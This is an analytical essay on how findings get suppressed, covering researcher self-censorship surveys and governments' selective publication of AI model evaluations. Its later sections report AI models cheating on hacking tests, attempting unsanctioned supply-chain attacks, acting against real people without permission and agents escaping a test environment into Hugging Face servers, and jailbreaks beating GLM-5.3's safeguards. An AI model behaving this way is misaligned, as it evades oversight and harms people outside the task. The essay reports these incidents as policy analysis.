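The public evidence favours an animal origin, but not by enough to rule out a laboratory accident. China has not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, detailed records of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets or information about work and safety in its laboratories, according to WHO (2025). A near-identical virus in a stored sample taken from a farmed animal before the outbreak would nearly settle the question, as would a laboratory record of such a virus from before December 2019. Laboratory records showing no such virus would prove less, because someone could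 have altered them, but stored blood from the staff could provide a check. Sequences from the earliest patients might show where the virus first spread, though not necessarily how it got there.

### What made an answer possible

The Soviet state hid the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak, but the pathologists' tissue samples survived the state's collapse, and scientists later recovered the anthrax genome from them. The yellow rain samples no longer exist, and nobody can now test the animals that left the Wuhan market.

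Having outside laboratories test samples is a cheap safeguard, but governments in a hurry skip it. In August 1998 the United States destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan, saying the factory had made an ingredient of nerve gas. The published evidence was a single soil sample, and no laboratory in a neutral country had confirmed the result.

Access to the evidence is harder to get when the accused state controls it. Laos and Vietnam kept out United Nations investigators, who could reach no firm conclusion in 1982. Meselson's team did not reach Sverdlovsk until thirteen years after the outbreak. Since 1997, the Chemical Weapons Convention has given inspectors the right to visit places where an attack may have happened, take samples and interview witnesses. Tucker thinks such a visit would probably have resolved the yellow rain charge at the time.

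Some of the best evidence came from scientists whose results contradicted their own governments. Scientists at Porton had known about the pollen for eleven months when a British minister declared full support for the American charge in December 1982. They kept testing and found no toxin, and Parliament had their results by 1986.

Douglas Feith, a former Reagan administration official, argues that waiting for scientific proof would have risked thousands of lives if the attacks were real. He is right that a government can voice concern on weak evidence, but Haig could have said that refugees were reporting attacks, that one laboratory had found a toxin and that others were checking. That statement would have put pressure on the Soviet Union and its allies, and the government could have dropped the charge when the other laboratories found nothing.

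## Self-censorship and research that is never done

Self-censorship is a researcher's decision not to study, write or say something for fear of the consequences. If the research is never done, there are no results to release later. The scientists at Porton who found pollen in the yellow rain samples, by contrast, kept records, and Parliament eventually saw their results. Suppose an engineer at the reactor laboratory thinks of testing the emergency pumps with the main power off, but remembers what happened to a colleague who brought bad news and proposes a study of pump bearings instead. The ministry has not refused the pump test, and the bearing study may be good work.

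The sociologists Scott Frickel and David Hess and their colleagues use the term "undone science" for questions that stay unstudied because nobody with the power to get the work done wants the answer. In *Undone Science*, Hess focuses mainly on the gaps that matter to people campaigning to change an industry. Research can go undone without anyone being afraid. For example, the Atomic Energy Commission let its main test of emergency cooling fall years behind because its managers preferred breeder reactors. A frightened researcher may still do the study under a duller title, in which case little knowledge is lost.

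A study may also be missing for innocent reasons, such as a dull question, a high cost, or nobody having thought of it. Distinguishing these reasons from self-censorship requires a comparison. The gap in Soviet cosmology is visible because Western scientists were publishing models of the universe in the same years. Without a comparison like that, investigators either ask scientists what they have avoided or count words in grants and papers before and after a political shock.

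### A list of grants

In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, tried to cancel five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour. The House rejected his amendment by two votes. That October a congressional aide meant to send NIH a list of ten grants but sent the wrong document, which named more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. A conservative Christian lobbying group later said it had written the list. NIH reviewed every grant, defended them all and withdrew no money.

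*The Chilling Effect* (Kempner, 2008) examined what the researchers did next. Kempner interviewed 30 of them, then sent a survey to all 162 people named in the controversy, of whom 82 (51 per cent) completed it. Half of the respondents said they now removed "red flag" words, such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange", from the titles and abstracts of their grant applications. One wrote, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". Another 7 per cent had reframed studies to make them less sensitive, and 17 per cent had dropped studies or not renewed them. The topics they avoided included abortion, condom use and childhood sexual abuse. Four people said they had changed jobs, left the country or left academic research because of the controversy.

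Just over half of the researchers thought NIH had become less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour, but only a third thought their own chances of funding had fallen. They believed careful wording would protect them, and some said NIH staff had recommended it.

All researchers fit their proposals to what funders want, so Kempner counted only the changes that people blamed on the controversy. Her figures depend on what people remembered two or three years later. She also had no comparison group of similar researchers who were not on the list, and she says the study cannot establish cause. Her sample could be biased in either direction, because three researchers refused to take part for fear that someone might subpoena the data, while eight were keen to talk.

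### Duty and fear in Canada

In 2007 Environment Canada, a federal department, began requiring its scientists to arrange media interviews through communications staff. In June 2013 PIPSC, the main union for Canada's federal scientists, invited 15,398 members to take an online survey, and 4,069 (26 per cent) did. PIPSC's *The Big Chill* (2013) reports that 90 per cent of respondents said they were not allowed to speak "freely and without constraints" to the media about their work. It also reports that 86 per cent said that if their department made a decision that could harm health, safety or the environment, they could not share their concerns publicly without fear of censure or retaliation. Twenty-four per cent said they had often or sometimes been asked to leave out or alter technical information or conclusions for non-scientific reasons. That figure includes requests from companies, campaigners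 and other departments, and it falls to 19 per cent when only requests from managers and political staff are counted.

Half the respondents knew of cases in which political interference had compromised health, safety or the environment. Thousands of them may have had the same well-known case in mind, so the figure does not show how many cases there were. Global News' *Government scientists feel muzzled according to union survey* reports that Greg Rickford, the minister for science, replied that the government had made record investments in science. His statement did not address whether scientists could talk about the results.

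He would have done better to answer that restraint in speech is part of working for a government. If any engineer may announce conclusions on the ministry's behalf, the public cannot tell which ones the ministry stands behind, and ministers will stop asking for frank advice from staff who argue with them on television. Among the scientists, 37 per cent wanted the government to share findings without any restriction, but 61 per cent accepted restrictions in certain cases, such as national security. On this view the 90 per cent figure is not very alarming, because the question was about permission, and "no" was the correct answer for a scientist whose department required approval for every interview.

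A later survey helps to separate duty from fear. A new government took office in late 2015, declared federal scientists free to speak to the media and scrapped the old communications policy. PIPSC repeated most of its questions in 2017, and 3,025 of 16,377 members answered (18.5 per cent). PIPSC's *Defrosting Public Science* reports that the share who could not speak freely fell from 90 to 53 per cent, but the share who feared censure or retaliation fell only from 86 to 73 per cent. Fear seems to have persisted after the policy ended, and several respondents blamed middle managers who carried on as before. But the question about retaliation concerned public criticism of one's own department, which many employers would punish under any policy, so some of the 73 per cent were probably describing duty as well as fear.

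A duty of restraint is usually written down, applies to good news as much as bad, and covers what employees say outside the agency. It does not stop an engineer from telling her supervisor about a faulty pump. One Canadian respondent wrote in 2013 that "even expressing mild concern with a chosen plan of action" could bring a harsh reaction. The respondent was describing advice to decision-makers, so a duty of confidentiality does not explain the reaction. Surveys would better separate this duty from self-censorship if they included questions on whether scientists had kept quiet in front of their own superiors, and whether they needed the same permission to announce reassuring results as alarming ones.

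### The people who do not answer

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) has surveyed US federal scientists since 2005. *Perceived losses of scientific integrity under the Trump administration* (Goldman, Carter and colleagues, 2020) reports that the UCS invited more than 63,000 scientists at 16 agencies to take part in 2018. The UCS reported that 18 per cent of respondents had been told or asked to omit the phrase "climate change" from their work (47 per cent at the National Park Service). Twenty per cent said they had censored themselves on the subject.

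PsyPost's *Federal scientists feel scientific integrity has dropped under the Trump administration* (2020) reports that few scientists responded to the UCS survey, and that leaders at several agencies had discouraged staff from taking part or told them not to. Pressure on scientists can therefore reduce the number who report it. UCS, which campaigns on scientific integrity, replied in *We Surveyed Thousands of Federal Scientists* that it had never claimed its respondents represented whole agencies. Its 2022 survey had an even lower response rate, with answers from 1,828 of 46,616 scientists, or less than 4 per cent, according to PEER, a group that supports public employees.

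Nobody knows how the people who didn't respond would have answered, but their possible effect on the results can be calculated. If a share *r* of the people invited respond, and a share *p* of those report something, the true share among everyone invited lies between *rp* (if none of the others would have reported it) and *rp* + 1 − *r* (if all of them would have). For the red-flag words in Kempner's study, *r* and *p* are both 0.51, so between 26 and 75 per cent of the people named in the controversy had cut words. The same calculation suggests that at least about a fifth of the Canadian scientists feared retaliation in 2013. When only 4 per cent respond, the lower limit is close to zero whatever they report.

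### American scientists since 2025

SciOPS, a survey panel run from Arizona State University, questioned academic scientists about changes in US policy since January 2025 and reports that 55 per cent had edited keywords in research proposals. The Conversation's *US Researchers Say Trump’s Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*, by two of the researchers, describes the same answer as "reviewed or adjusted" keywords, so scientists who checked a proposal but changed nothing may also have been counted. Almost half had reframed a research topic, and more than a third had abandoned plans for research on at least one topic. The question covered only steps scientists took because they worried about consequences for their work or career, which is close to the definition of self-censorship. The sample was small, with 280 scientists from 131 universities, so chance alone could move each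 figure by about 6 percentage points. The article gives no response rate.

Ithaka S+R's *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* (2026) reports on a larger survey, with 4,003 responses from autumn 2025. Twenty per cent of respondents said they had avoided certain research topics in the past five years because of changes in state law or policy. The figure was 29 per cent in the states that restrict teaching on subjects such as race and gender. These answers do not measure fear of the federal government. The response rate was also only 2.98 per cent, so the true share of invited researchers who had avoided topics for this reason could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 98 per cent.

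The differences between fields suggest that people were avoiding the subjects the laws affect. The odds of having avoided a topic were about a third as high for mathematicians as for social scientists, and more than twice as high for education researchers as for social scientists. If the survey had simply attracted people who were angry with politicians, the mathematicians who responded should have reported avoidance about as often as everyone else.

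### Counting words

Unlike surveys, word counts do not depend on who is willing to answer. The news site Grist counted grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF) whose titles or abstracts mentioned "climate change", and found 889 in 2023 and 148 in 2025, according to Government Executive (2026). Part of the fall occurred because officials had approved fewer grants on the subject. But "extreme weather" became more common, and Trent Ford, the state climatologist of Illinois, said he had started using terms like "weather extremes" in his proposals. The count cannot separate the effect of officials' decisions from that of applicants' choices.

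Public grant records can make a change in wording look earlier than it was. A study of 17,701 NIH grants found that the rate of diversity-related words in their abstracts halved between October and November 2024, according to BMJ Group. President Trump did not take office until January 2025, and applicants usually write their abstracts months before they win a grant. *Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) offers a likely explanation. It compares the summaries of continuing NIH projects from one year to the next. Among awards that had contained sensitive words and that NIH issued before Trump took office, 23 per cent of the summaries had changed, against less than 1 per cent of the others. Somebody apparently revised them after the award, and the public database shows the revised wording under the original date.

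NIH itself had ordered many such changes. In March 2025 it told staff to have "DEI language" (diversity, equity and inclusion) removed from grants for other kinds of research before releasing the money. Of 5,461 continuing projects whose summaries had contained a listed word, 40 per cent contained none a year later. In the previous year the figure was 0.08 per cent. The SciOPS figure for keywords probably includes both researchers who cut words on NIH's instructions and those who, like Kempner's respondents, were guessing at a danger.

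Because NIH keeps its list of flagged words secret, applicants cannot check a new proposal against it, and cautious ones will probably cut more than it requires. Norton, an NIH employee, said in R&D World's *NIH employees warn of institutionalized destruction one year after Bethesda Declaration* that programme officers saw only the words flagged in each grant.

The edits also damaged the record that outsiders would use to look for undone research. NIH calculates its spending on each topic with software that reads project descriptions. Xie and colleagues followed projects that were still receiving money and that the software had classed as minority health research. Of those with unchanged summaries, 99 per cent stayed in the category, but of those whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic group, only 16 per cent did. Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that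 had dropped such a name, and found that 49 had changed a stated aim or another part of the research plan as well as the wording. The edited text doesn't show whether the scientists changed what they did, but some were running trials that still listed the group among the people they wanted to recruit. Anyone relying on NIH's totals could therefore conclude that research had stopped when at least some of it was continuing.

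### Economists and the flagged words

A more credible method compares researchers who were exposed to political pressure with similar researchers who were less exposed. It suits economics because economists often post working papers before journal review, so a paper's date is close to when it was written. For *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) collected 28,081 working papers from January 2020 to June 2026. They divided American universities by how much of their research money came from the federal government. In early 2025 the press published a list of words that federal agencies were flagging. If the list frightened economists, those at universities more dependent on federal money should have cut back more on using those words.

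Rohner and colleagues measured the share of papers whose abstracts used a flagged word in connection with gender, race or the environment. At the dependent universities, this share fell by 2.5 percentage points relative to the change at the others. Only about one paper in nine in the whole sample used the words in this way, so the fall is large if it is real. If the list had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this big about one time in twenty.

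Several checks support the comparison. The two groups of universities had followed similar trends before 2025. A second comparison, with British economists, gave a similar result, and the less dependent American universities did not diverge from the British ones. Lost grants are a poor explanation, since economics receives little federal money and the fall also occurred in papers that acknowledged none. Economists also did more than change their vocabulary, because about half the fall came from papers whose main question was about gender, race or the environment.

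The size of the effect is much less certain. When Rohner and colleagues classified each author by his or her own university instead of by the whole team's, the fall shrank to 1.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The first version of their paper, in February 2026, put the fall at 7.5 points, using about half as many papers and a measure based on NSF money alone. Their estimate shrank by two-thirds within nine months, so it is too unstable to rely on, though its direction has stayed the same. Even an exact figure would not show what the abandoned studies would have found.

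Other comparisons come closer to rivalry between states. Rohner and colleagues cite work by Aghion and colleagues (2023) on the China Initiative, which made it harder to fund and run joint projects between American and Chinese researchers. The initiative damaged Chinese scholars' careers and collaboration between the two countries. Another study they cite found that scientists cut off from the best foreign research during and after the First World War produced less. Because such studies measure careers and output, they would not detect a field that published as many papers as ever while avoiding every question about harm.

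### Weapons laboratories and AI

Nearly all of this evidence comes from health, environmental and social research, so applying it to weapons laboratories is an inference. Weapons scientists have strong reasons for caution, because they can lose their security clearance or go to prison for talking, and few other employers need their skills. If self-censorship is common in these laboratories, it is probably worst where Soviet suppression was, on questions whose answers do not affect whether the weapon works.

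None of these surveys covers AI safety researchers as a group. In Ithaka S+R's data, computer scientists were about as likely as social scientists to have avoided a topic, but the estimate is imprecise, and state laws on teaching about race have little bearing on research into whether an AI model is dangerous. SciOPS included computer scientists, but its 280 respondents are too few to support strong conclusions about any one field. The US government has changed the wording of its agreements with AI researchers, but the experience of health researchers cannot show how many AI researchers changed their research questions as a result.

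A survey of the field would also have to establish whom researchers fear. Many work for the companies whose models they study, and those who keep quiet to please their employer may not be responding to state pressure. Some may also fear their colleagues' reactions. Rohner and colleagues cite researchers who argue that scientists themselves often drive censorship in science, partly to protect themselves and partly out of concern for their peers or for vulnerable groups. The survey would therefore need to cover both what research people had dropped and whose reaction they feared. Researchers in less contested branches of computing could answer the same questions as a comparison.

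## What governments have done with AI test results

The surveys of self-censorship don't cover AI safety research, but the government offices that test AI models keep dated lists of their publications. Since the start of 2025, the only named models for which the American office has published full reviews have been Chinese.

AI test results differ from safety findings in older fields because the same result can be both welcome and alarming. If a model breaks into a simulated company network, one minister can present this as proof of national leadership while another worries about hospital computers. In nuclear power, by contrast, evidence that a reactor could easily melt down was only bad news. Testers also check whether a model refuses dangerous requests and whether it does harmful things that nobody asked for, and bad results on those tests please no one. A government might therefore be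 glad to publish capability scores for its own country's models but prefer to withhold the other results.

### The American centre

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute under a 2023 executive order from President Biden, placing it inside the department's measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements did not provide for public reporting and left out other leading developers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute still published two reviews of American models that year, both with its British counterpart.

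In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had rewritten its research agreement with the institute's outside partners. NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of partners and asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". Governments are entitled to set research priorities, and the change didn't suppress any existing results. But partners could also read it as a hint about which results NIST did not want, and nobody has measured how many changed their plans.

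The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June and said it would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation. This double mandate is milder than the Atomic Energy Commission's because the centre does not build or license models. NIST describes CAISI as both the industry's main government contact for testing and a key part of efforts to advance American leadership in AI.

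The centre has had trouble keeping a director. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, officials pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, in April 2026 after four days in the job. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time, which may have counted against him, but no evidence links his removal to a test result. His successor, Chris Fall, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. Fall resigned in July after about three months, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. NIST's head has since also served as the centre's acting director.

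### June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave security agencies the leading role in judging the most capable AI models. He told officials to create a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, would decide which models were capable enough to be "covered frontier models". The Commerce Department would have only a consulting role, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). Companies could volunteer to show such models to the government, under nondisclosure terms, for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. Trump specified that this section of the order did not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

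A week later *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. The instruction came amid concern that advanced models could help people launch cyberattacks or make biological weapons, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A White House spokeswoman replied only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, writes that the pause covers public reports on the capabilities of "leading AI models". The instruction is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it exempted foreign models.

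The voluntary framework is not public either. On 3 August an unnamed White House official said it was finished but declined to describe it. The official said it was not classified, but that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that campaigns against authoritarian government, sued for the records on 1 September. Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's text, participants and criteria for giving companies early access to models, but not the classified benchmarks. CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. The two sides in the lawsuit reached an agreement that month, but the cyber director's office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

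The framework is a set of rules and contains no safety findings, but hiding it can keep outsiders from noticing that a result is missing, because they may not know which models the government has agreed to test, or for what. The security argument for hiding the framework is also weak. According to the complaint, officials had already shared it with selected AI companies. A description of who tests what is also far less useful to an attacker than a list of a model's weaknesses.

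### What the centre has published

The centre had published eight reviews of named models by early December 2026, according to its own list at NIST and the one kept by its British counterpart, AISI.

| Published | Model and developer | Country | Main finding or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), Anthropic | United States | Joint pre-deployment test with the British institute |
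| December 2024 | o1, OpenAI | United States | Joint pre-deployment test with the British institute |
| September 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, DeepSeek | China | Behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption |
| Late 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI | China | Most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind leading American ones |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek | China | About eight months behind leading American models |
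| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2, Z.ai | China | Overall ability similar to an American model of December 2025; helps users develop cyberattacks |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | China | Well behind the best American models at hacking (joint review with the British institute) |
| 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3, Z.ai | China | Most capable open-weight model at hacking |

Three of the eight reviews came out after the reported instruction, so the Associated Press went too far in November when it reported that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". The centre has also issued guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do.

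But the centre has not published a review of an American model since December 2024, almost eighteen months before Cairncross reportedly told it to pause. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. It has published only two, those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Companies have occasionally disclosed other results. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI disclosed that the centre had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI then fixed.

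The later reviews do include American models for comparison. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses a test called ExploitBench, which draws on 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The tester gives the model a flawed version of the software and the patch that repairs it, and the model must build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is the share of possible steps it completes, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, an American model, scored highest at 57 per cent, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 41 per cent and GLM-5.2 at 21 per cent.

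A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was less specific. Its text gives average scores for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them. In a simulated attack on a company network, those models completed 28.5 of 32 steps on average, and Kimi K3 completed 17.

### Why only Chinese models?

Selective publication means releasing findings that suit the publisher and withholding comparable ones that do not. The centre's record looks like selective publication, but there are several innocent explanations.

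Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs the centre to publish evaluations of frontier models, the most advanced ones, from China. The plan also asks it to assess American systems, but NIST mentions no duty to publish those results. The plan came before the reviews of Chinese models, so nobody selected those models because of their poor results. The arrangement still favours the American side, because poor American results can go unpublished without anyone deciding to hide a particular one.

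The Chinese models are also easier to test because their developers release the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without needing the developer's permission. Public warnings about open-weight models are also more urgent, because users can strip out the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the model. Other governments have tested these models too. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October and found that its ability to develop attack code had more than doubled since the previous version, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

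Yet American companies release open-weight models too. GovConExec's *NIST Review* shows that the 2025 DeepSeek review included OpenAI's gpt-oss only for comparison. The centre had less reason to warn people about gpt-oss, which was far from OpenAI's most capable model, but it could have published a review of it without asking anyone.

Confidentiality is a better explanation for unreleased models than for released ones. The companies' agreements never promised publication, and the June order provides for nondisclosure. But Anthropic and OpenAI models appeared in published reviews in 2024, and the British institute still publishes results on both companies' models. The agreements did not prevent the American centre from publishing scores in July for Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which it had tested with some safeguards switched off. The companies may have accepted the comparison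 because it made them look good, but might have objected to a full review of their own models.

The centre's reporting on Chinese models seems fair, because it includes favourable results that a propagandist would have left out. It reported that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and that none of the publicly known attacks the centre tried could trick the model into working for an attacker. It also reported less flattering results, such as that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive questions about biology than American models did.

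Any bias therefore lies in the choice of models, and outsiders cannot tell whether that choice hides anything. The centre may have dozens of reassuring results on American models that it has left unpublished out of habit or caution, and it may also have alarming ones. To remove the doubt, the government could publish a safeguards review of one released American model in the same format as the GLM-5.2 report.

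### The government's case and its critics

Officials are right that some test results contain dangerous information. Criminals could use a list of flaws that a model had found in hospital software, or a method for getting past a model's safeguards that the company had not yet blocked.

The security argument is a good reason to leave out methods, but a weaker one to leave out scores. The GLM-5.2 report already separates the two by giving the rate at which the model answered sensitive biology questions without printing the questions. The argument also fits the reviews of Chinese models badly. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 never refused on ten attack-building tasks. A criminal could use that finding to choose which free model to download, but could also learn it by trying the model, so publication probably did little extra harm. If that was safe to publish, it is hard to see why a full review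 of a closed American model would be too dangerous, since the company can monitor and repair the model.

Cairncross made a broader case for the government's approach at a security conference in August. He said industry and government needed a flexible way to share information, and that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" officials finished writing it, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026). AI does change quickly enough to make fixed rules a problem, but his argument is about binding rules. Officials can publish a voluntary framework and revise it as often as they like.

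Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. Budd (2026) supported giving the NSA a role but asked them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible", because open findings help other researchers and AI companies. He also praised the centre for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones and for exposing security flaws in DeepSeek's models. The centre continued to publish such research on Chinese models, so the administration has met the part of his request that helps the United States compete with China.

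OpenAI had called for a stronger centre about a week before the *Journal*'s story. This gives some reason to doubt that officials are protecting the industry from scrutiny, though a company may also want a government test it can cite to customers.

The White House has since become more involved with the centre. In the spring Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage it with him, and in October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A White House official attributed the planned move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. On 8 November the Associated Press reported, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to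 a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff from reprisals.

Supporters of the move say it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which it needs. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, although it covers the companies that build most of the leading models. Test results are also more useful if they reach someone who can act on them. Critics worry that political staff could soften or withhold findings to please the technology industry.

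Both effects are possible, and nobody has shown that the White House has altered a result. But an informal arrangement makes alteration harder to detect. If the White House changes a report that a director has formally submitted, the two versions can be compared, whereas if an official telephones before anyone writes the report, there may be only one version.

### Britain publishes more

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before the Americans dropped "safety" from their own institute's name. Ministers said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons. After the change, it still published unwelcome results about leading American models.

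In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was significantly better than earlier models at simulated cyberattacks with many steps. It soon published similar results for GPT-5.5, which completed one of those attacks from start to finish. In July it said it had found models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. (In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will then install.)

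AISI also disclosed a failure of its own in an incident report. During a routine test, AI agents it was running took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. In October, the institute published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack. If AISI had wanted only good publicity, it would have called the incident a technical fault and given no further details.

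This record weakens two of the American excuses, because it shows that a government can publish results despite closed models and company agreements, and can report on hacking without printing instructions for it. But Britain has less at stake. A report that an American model misbehaves does not threaten a British champion, and it gives ministers a reason to fund the institute. The nearest equivalent to a British champion is Google DeepMind, which is American-owned but based in London. No title on the institute's list for 2026 names a Google model. That may be chance, and some of the reports cover several companies, but nobody has yet seen the institute publish a damaging report on a model that ministers regard as partly their own.

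British law offers little protection either. Ministers created the institute inside the technology department without an Act of Parliament, and companies give it access voluntarily. The institute has published freely, but a minister could pause its reports without Parliament's permission, and a company that disliked them could stop cooperating.

### What China tests and what it publishes

Chinese companies must test their models before offering them to the public. Rules in force since August 2023 require public AI services that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers are to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer. The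 list of forbidden content begins with threats to state power and to "core socialist values", and also includes discrimination and violence.

Much of this testing is therefore censorship. Developers must prevent their models from accurately describing the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The regulator announces which services have registered but does not publish their test results, so a reader cannot tell whether a model nearly failed for helping with bomb-making or for discussing Taiwan.

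Researchers in China also publish on the dangers that worry Western testers. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory released *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a study of Chinese and American models. The study placed most of them in a middle "yellow" zone for their ability to persuade and manipulate people, and could not rule out the same rating for biological and chemical risks. None crossed the laboratory's red lines. The American centre also gives both countries' models the same tests, but since 2025 its reviews have included American models only for comparison with Chinese ones.

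More recently, in August 2026, Z.ai said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the model's weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, called this the first time a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as the reason for a delay, eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reported. Two universities and several Chinese security firms helped test the model, and the team found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026).

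GLM-5.3's safeguards were still poor. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, got past them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and they reported that the same attacks never worked on Anthropic's protected models. A customer should not rely on that comparison alone, but anyone can check the claim about GLM-5.3 because its weights are public.

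Chinese officials may be suppressing findings about AI, just as they controlled publications on the origin of Covid-19, and censorship would make such cases hard to find. But Chinese developers have given up much of their power to hide a model's faults by releasing its weights, and the government has let them. Testers in Washington, London and Tokyo could examine GLM-5.3 without asking anyone in Beijing, whereas a Chinese institute would need the company's consent to check an unreleased American model.

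### Pressure on the companies

Most findings about the dangers of AI models come from the companies that build them, because their staff test a model before any government sees it. A government can therefore affect what the public learns by penalising companies for being candid, without interfering with its own testing centre.

Gizmodo reports that early in 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic objected to mass surveillance of Americans and to weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Its objection to the weapons rested partly on a safety finding that current models are not reliable enough for the task. The Pentagon had a reasonable argument that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how the armed forces use lawful tools, and it could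 have bought from another company. The designation went further by using the government's power to warn others off Anthropic, and it did not address the finding about reliability. This comes close to discrediting the source of a safety finding, although the dispute was mainly about who sets the terms of use.

On 12 June, ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department's export control bureau sent Anthropic a directive about the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company had ninety minutes to comply, and the directive led to a worldwide suspension of access, according to Protect Democracy. The bureau used a power that no government had ever applied to an AI model. Some organisations chosen by government agencies soon regained access to Mythos 5, and on 30 June the bureau lifted the controls on both models. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI privately agreed in late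 June to limit its most advanced models to customers the government had vetted.

The suspension may have been justified. The Congressional Research Service describes the case as involving a model with advanced hacking abilities, and governments are supposed to act on such dangers. But officials published no test result that would explain why these two models were too dangerous on 12 June and acceptable eighteen days later. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a competitor's model with the same scores would have received the same order. Whether or not the suspension was punishment, it was bound to look like it because it was unexplained and came so soon after the Pentagon dispute.

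The June directive also gives companies a reason to test less. Anthropic had told the public that its Mythos models could build cyberattacks, and had at first limited access for that reason. Suppose another company suspects that the model it is about to release can do the same. If the company tests thoroughly and reports what it finds, it risks losing its customers for weeks, whereas if it runs fewer tests, it can truthfully say that it knows of no such ability. There is no evidence that any company has made this choice because of the directive, but such self-censorship would leave little evidence. A published threshold would reduce the temptation, because companies could work out in advance which results would bring a suspension.

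Companies have continued to report serious failures. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August. Independent evaluators invited by OpenAI released their own analysis the same day, reconstructing how about 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI had strong reasons to be open about the break-in, since the victim was another company that knew about it. No outside company would have known about anything that OpenAI's staff and the government's testers found in private.

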